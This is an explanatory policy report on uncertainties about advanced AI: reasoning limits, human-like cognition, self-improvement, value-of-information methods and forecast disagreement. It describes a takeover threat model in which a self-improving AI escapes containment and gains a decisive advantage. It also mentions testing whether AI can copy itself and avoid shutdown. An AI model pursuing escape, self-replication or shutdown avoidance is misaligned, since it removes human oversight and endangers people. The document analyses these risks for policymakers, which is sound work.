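# Decision-relevant uncertainties about advanced AI: reasoning limits, human-like cognition and self-improvement

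## What are the three uncertainties, and when does one matter for a decision?

In policy discussion, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means the most capable general-purpose systems now in use and the stronger ones that may follow them. These systems write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. People who advise governments on them disagree sharply about what to do, and a good part of the disagreement comes from three technical questions:

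- Can current methods reach human-level reasoning? Human-level here means solving unfamiliar problems, including open-ended ones whose results need judgement to assess, about as well as a capable human professional.
- Do advanced systems think in human-like ways? They could resemble people in their behaviour, their internal concepts, the steps by which they solve problems, or their motives, and a match on one of these does not guarantee a match on the rest.
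- Can AI improve AI fast enough to speed up its own progress? The strong version is self-sustaining acceleration: progress that keeps getting faster through AI's own contribution, without growth in human labour or computing power.

An official choosing between two rules does not need all three answers equally, because only some of them would change the choice.

### How developers make and run current systems

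Developers build current AI systems by training a large neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. An optimisation procedure first adjusts these numbers until the network predicts huge collections of text and other data well. Developers then train the network further, with much of this training done by reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever scored well. When someone uses the system, it can use extra computing power to work through intermediate steps before answering. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) attribute a growing share of recent gains to what happens after the initial training. The intermediate steps helped most in mathematics, software engineering and science, though larger initial training runs also continued to improve performance.

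Nobody programs the resulting skills by hand. In *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) repeats a common phrase among researchers, that AI systems are "grown, not built". Smartphone engineers know what each component does and how the parts fit together, whereas the developers of a language model can test its behaviour but have no comparable understanding of its parts. This is a large part of why the three questions remain open even to people with full access to the systems.

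### Why a date for AGI is a poor substitute

Public debate tends to reduce the three questions to when we will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. Toner deliberately leaves out that question and "P(doom)", the probability someone gives to AI causing a catastrophe, because she finds neither productive. She doesn't argue this at length, but there is a good case for it.

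Any date for the arrival of human-level AI depends on how "human-level" is defined. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets the bar at the intelligence of an average human. A Google DeepMind team, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, sets it at median human performance on most cognitive tasks, and adds that the first system to qualify will already be superhuman on many of them. Bengio and colleagues report that early in 2026, leading models could answer expert-level science questions but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. When abilities are this uneven, a small change in the definition can move the date a long way. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum and suggest that society may go through a series of transformations instead of a single step, in which case no one date would mark the change.

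A date alone also doesn't show the reasons behind a forecast, and those reasons affect how to prepare. Suppose two advisers both say 2032. One expects current methods to improve steadily until then. The other expects them to stall for several years, then improve sharply within months once AI systems take over most AI research. The first adviser would spend the time helping schools, courts and employers adapt to gradual change. The second would want to know what is happening inside AI companies well before anything appears in a product.

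Forecasts of advanced AI have varied widely. Chalmers lists a 1996 prediction by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky of a "singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence, by 2021; Yudkowsky later dropped the estimate. Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI before 2040, whereas Genewein and colleagues think it may come within reach in a decade or less. Some of this variation is ordinary error, but some comes from compounding. When growth is exponential or faster, a modest disagreement about its rate leads to enormously different forecasts after a few years. Genewein and colleagues therefore warn that "the mean or median prediction may not be very informative for decision-making".

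Dates are still useful because lawmakers need some estimate of how long they have when a law takes four years to pass and enforce. But that estimate depends on how the three uncertainties are resolved, so it can't be more reliable than our answers to them.

### Toner's three debates

Toner splits the argument into three questions: how far the current paradigm can go, how much AI can improve AI, and whether future AI will still basically be a tool.

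Toner's main contribution on the first uncertainty is to make the question more precise. People often ask whether "scaling", meaning more computing power and more data, will be enough. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence put a question of this kind to 475 AI researchers for a March 2025 report, and 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. This is weaker evidence against current methods than it may seem, because no leading developer simply enlarges an old model. As Toner describes the work, researchers spend much of their time looking for new things that benefit from scaling, and in 2025 they believed they had several at an early stage, such as training models to reason. A respondent could therefore reject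 pure scaling and still expect the current approach, with additions of that sort, to produce general intelligence.

Toner asks instead whether AI is on a good branch of the "tech tree", a map of the technologies that people might develop. Developers may be able to continue along the present branch, or they may have to back up a little and take a neighbouring one, or back up a long way and perhaps abandon deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks). She observes that progress over the previous ten to fifteen years came from many small and medium-sized improvements, with no major change of paradigm, which favours the present branch. She also lists faults that count against it and that had persisted through several generations of models by May 2025: invented facts, unreliable performance, overconfidence, and no good way to learn from months of experience on a job.

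Her second debate is the self-improvement question. In May 2025 the evidence was suggestive but slight. Google had used AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to search for better algorithms, to cut the training time of one of its Gemini models by about 1%. Toner named several possible obstacles, including errors that humans must catch, poor judgement about which research is worth doing, and slow physical experiments. She did not claim to know which of these AI could eventually overcome.

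The third debate is easy to confuse with the question about human-like thinking. Toner starts with the view that AI is a tool, which she takes seriously. On this view, a person opens the application, asks for something, gets it and closes the application. The far end of her range is AI as something like a second species. She places AI as an optimisation process, like a market or a bureaucracy, between the two. Such a process keeps running when no single person is attending to it, and one can sensibly ask what it is optimising for, though it need not be a mind.

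Her middle case, the market, shows why whether an AI system is just a tool, which depends on its independence, is a separate question from whether it resembles a human. A market consists of human decisions but does not think like a human. Similarly, an AI system could solve problems by very human-like steps and do nothing between requests, while another could run a business for months by steps no human would take. The two questions overlap when a system has aims of its own, because it is then no longer just a tool, and one can then ask whether those aims resemble a person's.

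Another reason to keep them apart is that whether AI stays a tool is partly up to the people asking. Toner expects commercial pressure to favour very autonomous systems, but she allows that society might decide against building them. An adviser who tries to find out whether AI will remain a tool before choosing a policy is therefore partly asking what policy will be. By contrast, researchers can investigate how closely a given system resembles a human whatever the policy turns out to be.

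### Where the self-improvement question comes from

In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) touched on all three questions. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", thought its designers would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought, and supposed that ultraintelligent machines would design all later ones.

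Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than humans can. Chalmers reasons that if humans designed the first such machine, then that machine, being a better designer than they are, can design one better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines, which Good called an "intelligence explosion".

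Chalmers's version makes an exception for defeaters, his term for disasters, a lack of desire to build the next machine, or active prevention. Regulation would count as active prevention. Good also set a condition, which many quotations omit but the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge keeps in *Technological Singularity*. The machine would be the last invention humanity need make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In the same passage, Good judged it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

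The missed date does little damage to the argument. A more serious problem is that the argument describes a sequence of better machines but leaves open whether each step takes less time than the one before or ten times as long. Chalmers fills this gap by stipulating that the later steps come "within decades". Genewein and colleagues compare how quickly AI adds to research with how quickly further progress demands more research effort and resources. Roughly, an explosion requires the first rate to stay ahead of the second. Good also started from a machine that already beats everyone at everything, whereas the question in 2026 starts much earlier, with systems that do part of the research while humans do the rest.

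### When an answer is worth having

Good also helped develop a way to decide which of these questions deserve a policymaker's attention. In 1967 he published a short proof that a rational decision-maker never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) traces the idea back through the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954 and the logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931 to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey.

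The quantity behind the proof is the value of information: how much better a decision is expected to turn out if a question is answered before the choice is made. Write $L(a,s)$ for the loss from taking action $a$ when the true state of the world is $s$, and $P(s)$ for the probability of that state. For a complete answer, the value is

$$V = \min_a \sum_s P(s)\,L(a,s) \;-\; \sum_s P(s)\,\min_a L(a,s).$$

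The first term is the expected loss (the average weighted by probability) of the best single action chosen now. The second is the expected loss if the decision-maker learns the state before picking the best action for it. Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the two calculations differ only in the order of averaging and choosing. The value is zero if every answer leads to the same action, or if the decision-maker is already certain of the answer.

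Suppose a government must choose between a light rule and a strict rule for AI research. The numbers here are illustrative, and harm is in arbitrary units. The light rule leads to 100 units of harm if self-sustaining acceleration happens, because the government is unprepared, and none if it does not. The strict rule leads to 20 units if acceleration happens and 10 if it does not. The government puts the chance of acceleration at 20%.

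| Choice | Loss if acceleration happens (20%) | Loss if it does not (80%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rule | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Strict rule | 20 | 10 | 12 |
| Learn the answer first, then choose | 20 | 0 | 4 |

Although acceleration will probably not happen, the strict rule has the lower expected loss, 12 compared with 20. Knowing beforehand whether acceleration will happen would reduce the expected loss to 4, so that information is worth 8.

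With a probability $p$ of acceleration, the light rule has an expected loss of $100p$ and the strict rule $10 + 10p$. The two are equal at $p = 1/9$, about 11%, and the light rule has the lower expected loss only below that point. A disagreement about $p$ therefore affects the choice of rule only when the estimates fall on opposite sides of 11%. Advisers who say 20% and 80% should both recommend the strict rule, while advisers who say 5% and 15% should recommend different rules, even though their estimates are much closer. Learning for certain whether acceleration will happen reduces expected loss most for someone whose estimate is one in nine, by nearly 9, and by only 2 for someone at 80%.

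Real research seldom gives a complete answer. Suppose a study would raise an alarm in 80% of the cases where acceleration is coming and in 20% of the cases where it is not. After an alarm, the government's estimate of the chance of acceleration rises from 20% to 50%, and it keeps the strict rule. After an all-clear, the estimate falls to about 6%, and it switches to the light rule. The expected loss is then 8.8, so the study is worth 3.2, well under half the value of certainty.

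A different question is whether the system solves problems by human-like steps. Suppose the government thinks there is a one-in-three chance that it does, and would put the probability of acceleration at 30% if so and 15% if not, which averages to the same 20%. The answer would raise the government's estimate by half or lower it by a quarter, but both figures are above one in nine, so the strict rule is the better choice either way and the answer has no value for this decision. It could be valuable to someone else, such as an auditor deciding whether to trust a system's written reasoning. The value of information depends on both the question and the decision. A question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger question is called a crux, and forecasting researchers have formal methods for finding cruxes.

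The decision-maker must also be free to act on what they learn. Managers of large American dams, for example, worked under so many regulatory restrictions that forecasts of wet or dry weather two to three weeks ahead were of little or no value to them (One Health Trust, 2010). Better information about AI would likewise be of little or no value to a regulator whose statute permits only one response.

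Timing also matters. Good's proof assumes that obtaining evidence involves no loss. In the two-rule example, waiting for a complete answer makes sense only if the loss from delay is less than 8. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

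Finding out must also not change the thing in question. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, and is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago. Self-improving AI raises the same difficulty. The most direct way to learn whether AI-driven research speeds itself up is to let it run at full scale. The experiment would be meant to help the government choose rules, but if the research does speed up, the government may no longer have that choice.

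## How have researchers broken the uncertainty down, and how far apart are their forecasts?

Researchers can't safely settle the self-improvement question by letting the process run at full scale, so they have looked for smaller questions that bear on it and on the uncertainties about reasoning limits and human-like cognition. Some list possible futures and rule out those that make no sense. Others map which developments would have to cause which others, or ask forecasters which near-term event would most change their minds.

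### Listing the possible futures

Morphological analysis is a method for problems with many parts and no agreed equations. An analyst chooses the problem's dimensions, gives each one a short list of possible values, and treats every combination of values as a candidate future. The analyst then compares the values two at a time and removes every future that contains an incompatible pair.

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, used a version of the method with 14 dimensions. One is the paradigm that produces advanced AI, which can be current methods, a new paradigm, or a hybrid that adds something to current methods. Others include the speed of the transition, the kind of organisation that gets there first and the strength of international governance. Four dimensions have four values and ten have three, so the number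 of combinations is

$$4^4 \times 3^{10} = 15{,}116{,}544.$$

Ruling out just one pair of values, such as a slow transition together with advanced AI within 20 years, would remove more than a million combinations.

The researchers surveyed AI specialists, risk analysts and people from AI safety forums, and received 79 sets of ratings for each value's likelihood and 42 for its impact. The hybrid paradigm scored 0.72 for likelihood, a new paradigm 0.60 and current methods 0.50. Respondents rated each value separately, and some were unhappy that the values overlapped. The scores add up to 1.82, so they cannot be the probabilities of competing answers, but their order shows that respondents expected current methods to need additions. However, people answering in 2022 may well have counted as additions some methods that developers now treat as standard, such as reinforcement learning on reasoning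 tasks. If so, the hybrid answer has already partly come true, and a new survey would have to draw the line between current and hybrid methods differently.

Respondents also gave current methods the highest impact score, 0.76, compared with 0.42 for the hybrid and 0.34 for a new paradigm. They thought current methods were less likely to be enough, but would be more disruptive if they were.

The later steps are weaker. Kilian and colleagues scored each pair of values by averaging their separate likelihood scores. Human-level AGI had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive transition 0.55, so the pair received 0.53. But the likelihood of both happening can be no higher than 0.51, the likelihood of the less likely one. A clustering algorithm then sorted 1,120 pairs into four groups with similar scores, and the researchers wrote a scenario for each group. In the most severe, called "Emergence",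 current methods keep improving until spare computing power allows a sudden jump in ability before 2042. The researchers rate this scenario the least likely of the four, but because they averaged the scores, the rating mostly reflects low scores for its individual values.

The choice of dimensions matters at least as much as the scoring. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, began its 2025 scenarios with 25 parameters and kept nine, each with a yes-or-no answer, which still allows 512 combinations. It kept the question of whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research, but dropped whether a developer could go from half-automated research to superintelligence in under a month, because it thought this would mostly raise the chance of misalignment, meaning AI whose goals differ from its developers'. Someone worried that such a sudden jump would leave governments no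 time to respond would have kept that question.

CFG then discarded combinations that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows. It did so because it thought futures with misuse mattered more to policymakers, not because it thought the others unlikely. The ten or so remaining scenarios are useful for rehearsing decisions, but the share of them that contain a given event is not an estimate of that event's probability.

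### Mapping what would cause what

A list of combinations shows which answers can go together, but not how one leads to another. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew those links for one route to disaster, in which an AI system improves itself repeatedly, becomes far more intelligent than humans and takes control. They used a fault tree, a diagram that engineers also use to study accidents at nuclear power plants. It has the accident at the top and, below it, the events that would have to combine to produce it. In this tree, a catastrophe requires all six of the following:

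- Repeated self-improvement can produce superintelligence.
- People build a system capable of starting the process.
- Containment fails, and the resulting system gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
- Human attempts to give the system safe goals fail.
- The system does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum combined this with an influence diagram, which adds arrows from actions people could take to the events those actions might change. For example, review boards could stop the riskiest research projects, and restrictions built into hardware or software could help keep an AI contained. Since preventing any one of the conditions would prevent this catastrophe, a government can work on containment without first settling whether self-improvement can go that far.

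They attached no probabilities because they thought many were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. Anyone who adds them has to consider how the conditions depend on one another. For example, if each condition has a 50% chance of holding, the chance that all six hold is $0.5^6$, or about 1.6%, when they are independent, and 50% when they always hold or fail together. Multiplying six separate estimates could therefore make a catastrophe look about 30 times less likely than it is. It is safer to estimate each probability given the earlier conditions, such as how likely containment is to fail once a system capable of self-improvement exists.

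The tree also leaves out every route to catastrophe that doesn't involve self-improvement, so a low probability for this catastrophe would not mean that the overall risk of catastrophe from AI is low. Even if the first condition on the list were false, people could misuse much weaker systems or reach superhuman AI through steady human-led research.

### Asking what would change a forecast

Conditional trees start from forecasters' own beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute tested the method between May 2022 and October 2023. Researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *Conditional Trees*). Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of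 happening and would shift that probability a lot. Interviewees could also suppose that one of these events had happened and name another that would matter after it, which created the tree's branches.

The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle later. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and what their extinction forecast would become if it happened and if it did not. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which they measured as the expected change in a belief, whether or not it would change any decision.

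Researchers compared 13 of the new questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative (p = .025; chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in forty). For questions due to be settled between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but this result was not statistically significant.

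Even the questions that were nine times as informative were not very informative. The best was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and meet an ineffective response. On average, it provided 6.3% of the information that knowing for certain whether extinction would occur would have provided. The best platform question provided 0.28%, and one about machines reaching parity with human intelligence provided 0.14%. The parity question is the most familiar one about AI, but for these eight people it provided almost no information about extinction, though it might be very informative about jobs or schools.

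Eight is a small sample, and the superforecasters had to make quick judgements about very small probabilities many decades ahead. The method also takes a lot of work, with more than 20 interviews needed before forecasting could begin.

A conditional forecast combines what an event reveals about a risk with how the event changes that risk. A reader of a Forecasting Research Institute summary was surprised that the experts rated extinction more than twice as likely after a "warning shot", a serious AI incident short of extinction. Such an incident would be a sign that AI is dangerous, but it could also frighten governments into acting. The forecast can therefore guide what an official should believe after an incident, but it can't show whether a policy that makes incidents rarer would make extinction less likely. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study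 for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend asking forecasters directly how their predictions would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices.

### What kept two groups of forecasters apart

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an attempt by the same institute to bring opposed forecasters closer together. In April and May 2023 the institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. They disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

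The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of even this small change came from the discussion. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed the change to the new attention policymakers and the public gave AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

Misunderstanding does not explain the result very well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also made similar forecasts about human-level AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%.

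The two groups differed over what would happen afterwards: how soon AI would go far beyond human ability, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The groups were much closer on the probability of a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which the worried group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

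Events before 2030 could do little to settle a dispute of this kind. One of the most useful questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. The answer was expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The groups also mostly wanted different evidence. The worried participants cared most about progress in alignment, the work of giving AI the goals its developers intend, while the sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or harmful power-seeking in practice.

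Rosenberg and colleagues also point to a difference in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to less intelligent species after humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned this explanation. One pointed out that this would be a general difference in worldview only if the worried group also trusted such arguments on other subjects. Another suggested that anyone predicting a break with history has to supply a theory, whereas someone predicting continuity can cite the historical record. This second explanation seems at least as plausible as a difference in worldview, and the study can't distinguish between them.

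The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the 20% and 0.12% don't represent the range of expert opinion. They found the worried group through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and through the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. The gap may also matter less for policy than it seems. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying.

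### The spread of forecasts in 2026

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are also far apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from a standing panel surveyed in April and May. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the November forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. Later that month, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, as Digg (2026) reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg has used the term for AI that can do the kinds of cognitive task people typically can.

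| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median year 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
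| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg | Minimal AGI | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |

The panel's date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, to which the median expert gives 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%, and it reaches 50% some time between 2050 and 2065. The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying medians.

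Different milestones explain some of the spread. Legg's milestone is much less demanding than the panel's, and an automated AI researcher need only master one profession. But AI that beats top experts at virtually everything requires more skill than the panel's milestone, and Lifland and colleagues still give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The panel also required an affordable product on sale, which could add some delay, but hardly a decade, so most of the gap between these two forecasts must be real disagreement. Sarma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the whole field. Framing the same question differently can shift survey answers by 10 to 15 years, yet people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still disagree widely.

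The panel answered half a year earlier, before the evidence that most influenced Lifland and colleagues, which was METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up progress at the developer Anthropic. The estimate surprised them too, because even under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of such a large speed-up was less than 4%. Their forecasts had already shifted during the year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change and somewhat more confidence. Three months later, the forecasts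 moved sharply again. Forecasters should respond to evidence, but a date that moves this much because of one estimate depends heavily on that estimate being right.

Recent experience nevertheless favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. The Institute's panel shows the same pattern. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would complete software tasks that take a skilled human 3.4 hours, with 80% success. METR reported a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed. This is good evidence that the panel underestimated near-term progress, but weaker evidence about a milestone that covers every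 office profession. As Sarma and colleagues note, very few long-range forecasts have come due.

Under the panel's question, AGI counts as having arrived when more than half the panellists agree that it has, so each member is predicting what colleagues will say. According to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute revised its first panel report after critics objected to how it had presented answers to another question of this type.

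*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that only about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty, so finding the right expert would not remove it. Even assuming AGI arrives this century, the middle 50% of the experts' forecasts for its arrival ran from 2039 to 2065.

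The better questions may be settled too late to help. Most of the cruxes from the 2023 collaboration are due to be settled in 2030, three years after Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers. Sarma and colleagues suggest tracking several indicators in real time, including how much AI research developers have already automated.

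## Is there a reason in principle why current methods cannot reach human-level reasoning?

In the earliest forecasts of 2026, AI replaces the best human AI researchers within about a year. If current methods could not reach human-level reasoning, those forecasts would depend on someone inventing a new paradigm almost immediately. The arguments for such a limit vary widely in quality. One rests on mathematical proof, while others describe faults in today's systems that later ones may not have.

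### A fixed amount of computation per step

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each list. After the last layer, the model outputs one new token. It uses the same number of layers for each new token, whether the question is easy or hard.

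A transformer that answers in one pass cannot solve any problem outside a class called TC⁰, provided the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys this and other results that compare transformers with circuits built from simple logic gates. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits can solve it with a fixed number of layers of gates, however long the input, and a total number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input's length. The gates may compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. The proof replaces each part of a transformer layer with a small circuit and joins the circuits together. Because the number of transformer layers is fixed, the depth of the resulting circuit is fixed too.

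Tracking a ball under five or more cups through a long series of swaps is probably outside TC⁰. Each swap acts on the arrangement left by the previous one, so the swaps seem to require step-by-step processing. This remains uncertain because, as of August 2026, nobody had proved that TC⁰ excludes even one problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. A transformer with fixed precision has a tighter limit, which does not depend on an unproven assumption. It cannot determine in one pass whether most of the digits in an arbitrarily long string of ones and zeros are ones.

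However, current systems don't have to answer in one pass. The model writes an intermediate step, the system adds it to the input, and the next pass can read it. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) describes each intermediate token as "a kind of recurrent state", meaning that it carries the result of earlier work forward. In the cup problem, the model can write down the arrangement after every swap, so that each pass has to apply only one swap. What a transformer can solve then depends on how many steps it may write:

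| Intermediate steps, for an input of length $n$ | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $n$ | The cup problem, and others that need a fixed amount of memory |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything that any computer can compute |

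The exact results depend on assumptions about attention and precision. The proofs for the last two rows have a transformer simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer has nowhere to store the tape, so its intermediate tokens record each movement and symbol written. To find the symbol at the current position, it adds up the past movements to work out that position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads the symbol written then.

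The effect also appears in experiments. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports that intermediate steps greatly improved accuracy on several serial tasks, including a mathematical form of the cup problem, especially in models with few layers. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) accordingly treats output length as "a true computational resource".

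These results show that suitable parameter values exist, but not that training will find them. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe connecting the theory to trained models as a central challenge. Writing out steps also takes time, and a real model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Still, a limit on single-pass answers is a weak reason to expect current methods to fall short of human-level reasoning. People have a similar limit, since most can multiply two ten-digit numbers only by working through the steps on paper.

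### Errors that build up

A model that needs many steps has many chances to go wrong. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this argument against language models that produce text one token at a time. In February 2025 he told the news agency AFP that merely enlarging such models would not produce human-level AI (Fortune, 2025).

Suppose, for illustration, that a system gets each step right 99% of the time, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the result. The chance of completing 100 steps is

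$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37,$$

and the chance of completing 1,000 steps is about one in 23,000. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that nobody notices the errors. If the system checks every step and catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%. The length of task that it completes half the time grows from 69 steps to 693.

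Checking only the final result can be enough. A system that succeeds 37% of the time and can make ten independent attempts has about a 99% chance of at least one success. If a test reliably identifies a correct attempt, the system can discard the rest.

Errors may also cluster in particular tasks. Suppose a system makes no errors on nine tasks in ten and fails 10% of the steps on the tenth. Its average reliability is 99% per step, but it completes about 90% of 100-step tasks. The average error rate is therefore a poor guide to the length of task the system can complete.

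Open-ended tasks are harder because good checks are scarce. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, rejects an invalid step within moments. No comparable check exists for choosing a research direction. The first clear sign of a mistake may come after a year of work, and experts may disagree even then. Developers can use a second model to review the first one's work, but if both had similar training, they may miss the same errors. In the 100-step example, a reviewer that catches half of the errors raises the chance of success to 61%. A second, equally good reviewer raises it to 78% if the two make independent mistakes, but leaves it at 61% if they miss the same errors. Making ten attempts doesn't help much when nobody can tell which is best.

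This is a serious practical problem, but human professionals have it too. They misjudge research directions, and their reviewers often share their assumptions. To reach human level on open-ended work, AI systems would need to catch errors about as well as people do, which is much less demanding than catching nearly every error.

### Recombining the training data

Another argument is that models can carry out long procedures but can only recombine what was in their training data. Models sometimes reproduce training text word for word. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, accepts this but objects to treating all output as copied text, and suggests checking whether a given output matches something in the training set. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, argue that explaining models as pattern memorisers misunderstands how optimisation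 works. A simple training objective does not imply that the network learns a simple procedure. For example, a network trained to predict the digits after an equals sign can memorise the sums it has seen, but it will do better on new sums if it learns to add.

Logic puzzles became the best-known test of the argument in June 2025, when Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy fell to zero above a certain size, and near that size the models began to write less reasoning as the puzzles grew. Giving the models the solution procedure made little difference. Many readers concluded that the models were only matching patterns.

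Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. A tower of $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so the larger puzzles required answers too long for the models to write out. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, but models that failed to solve them were still marked wrong. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would produce the moves, models could write one for a tower they had previously failed to solve.

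The reply doesn't explain every failure, because accuracy also collapsed on puzzles whose solutions would have fitted. Accumulated errors could explain some of the others. A ten-disk puzzle requires 1,023 moves, and a system that makes 99.9% of its moves correctly would finish without an error only 36% of the time, even if it knew the procedure perfectly. Such a failure is therefore little evidence of whether a model has grasped a procedure or memorised examples.

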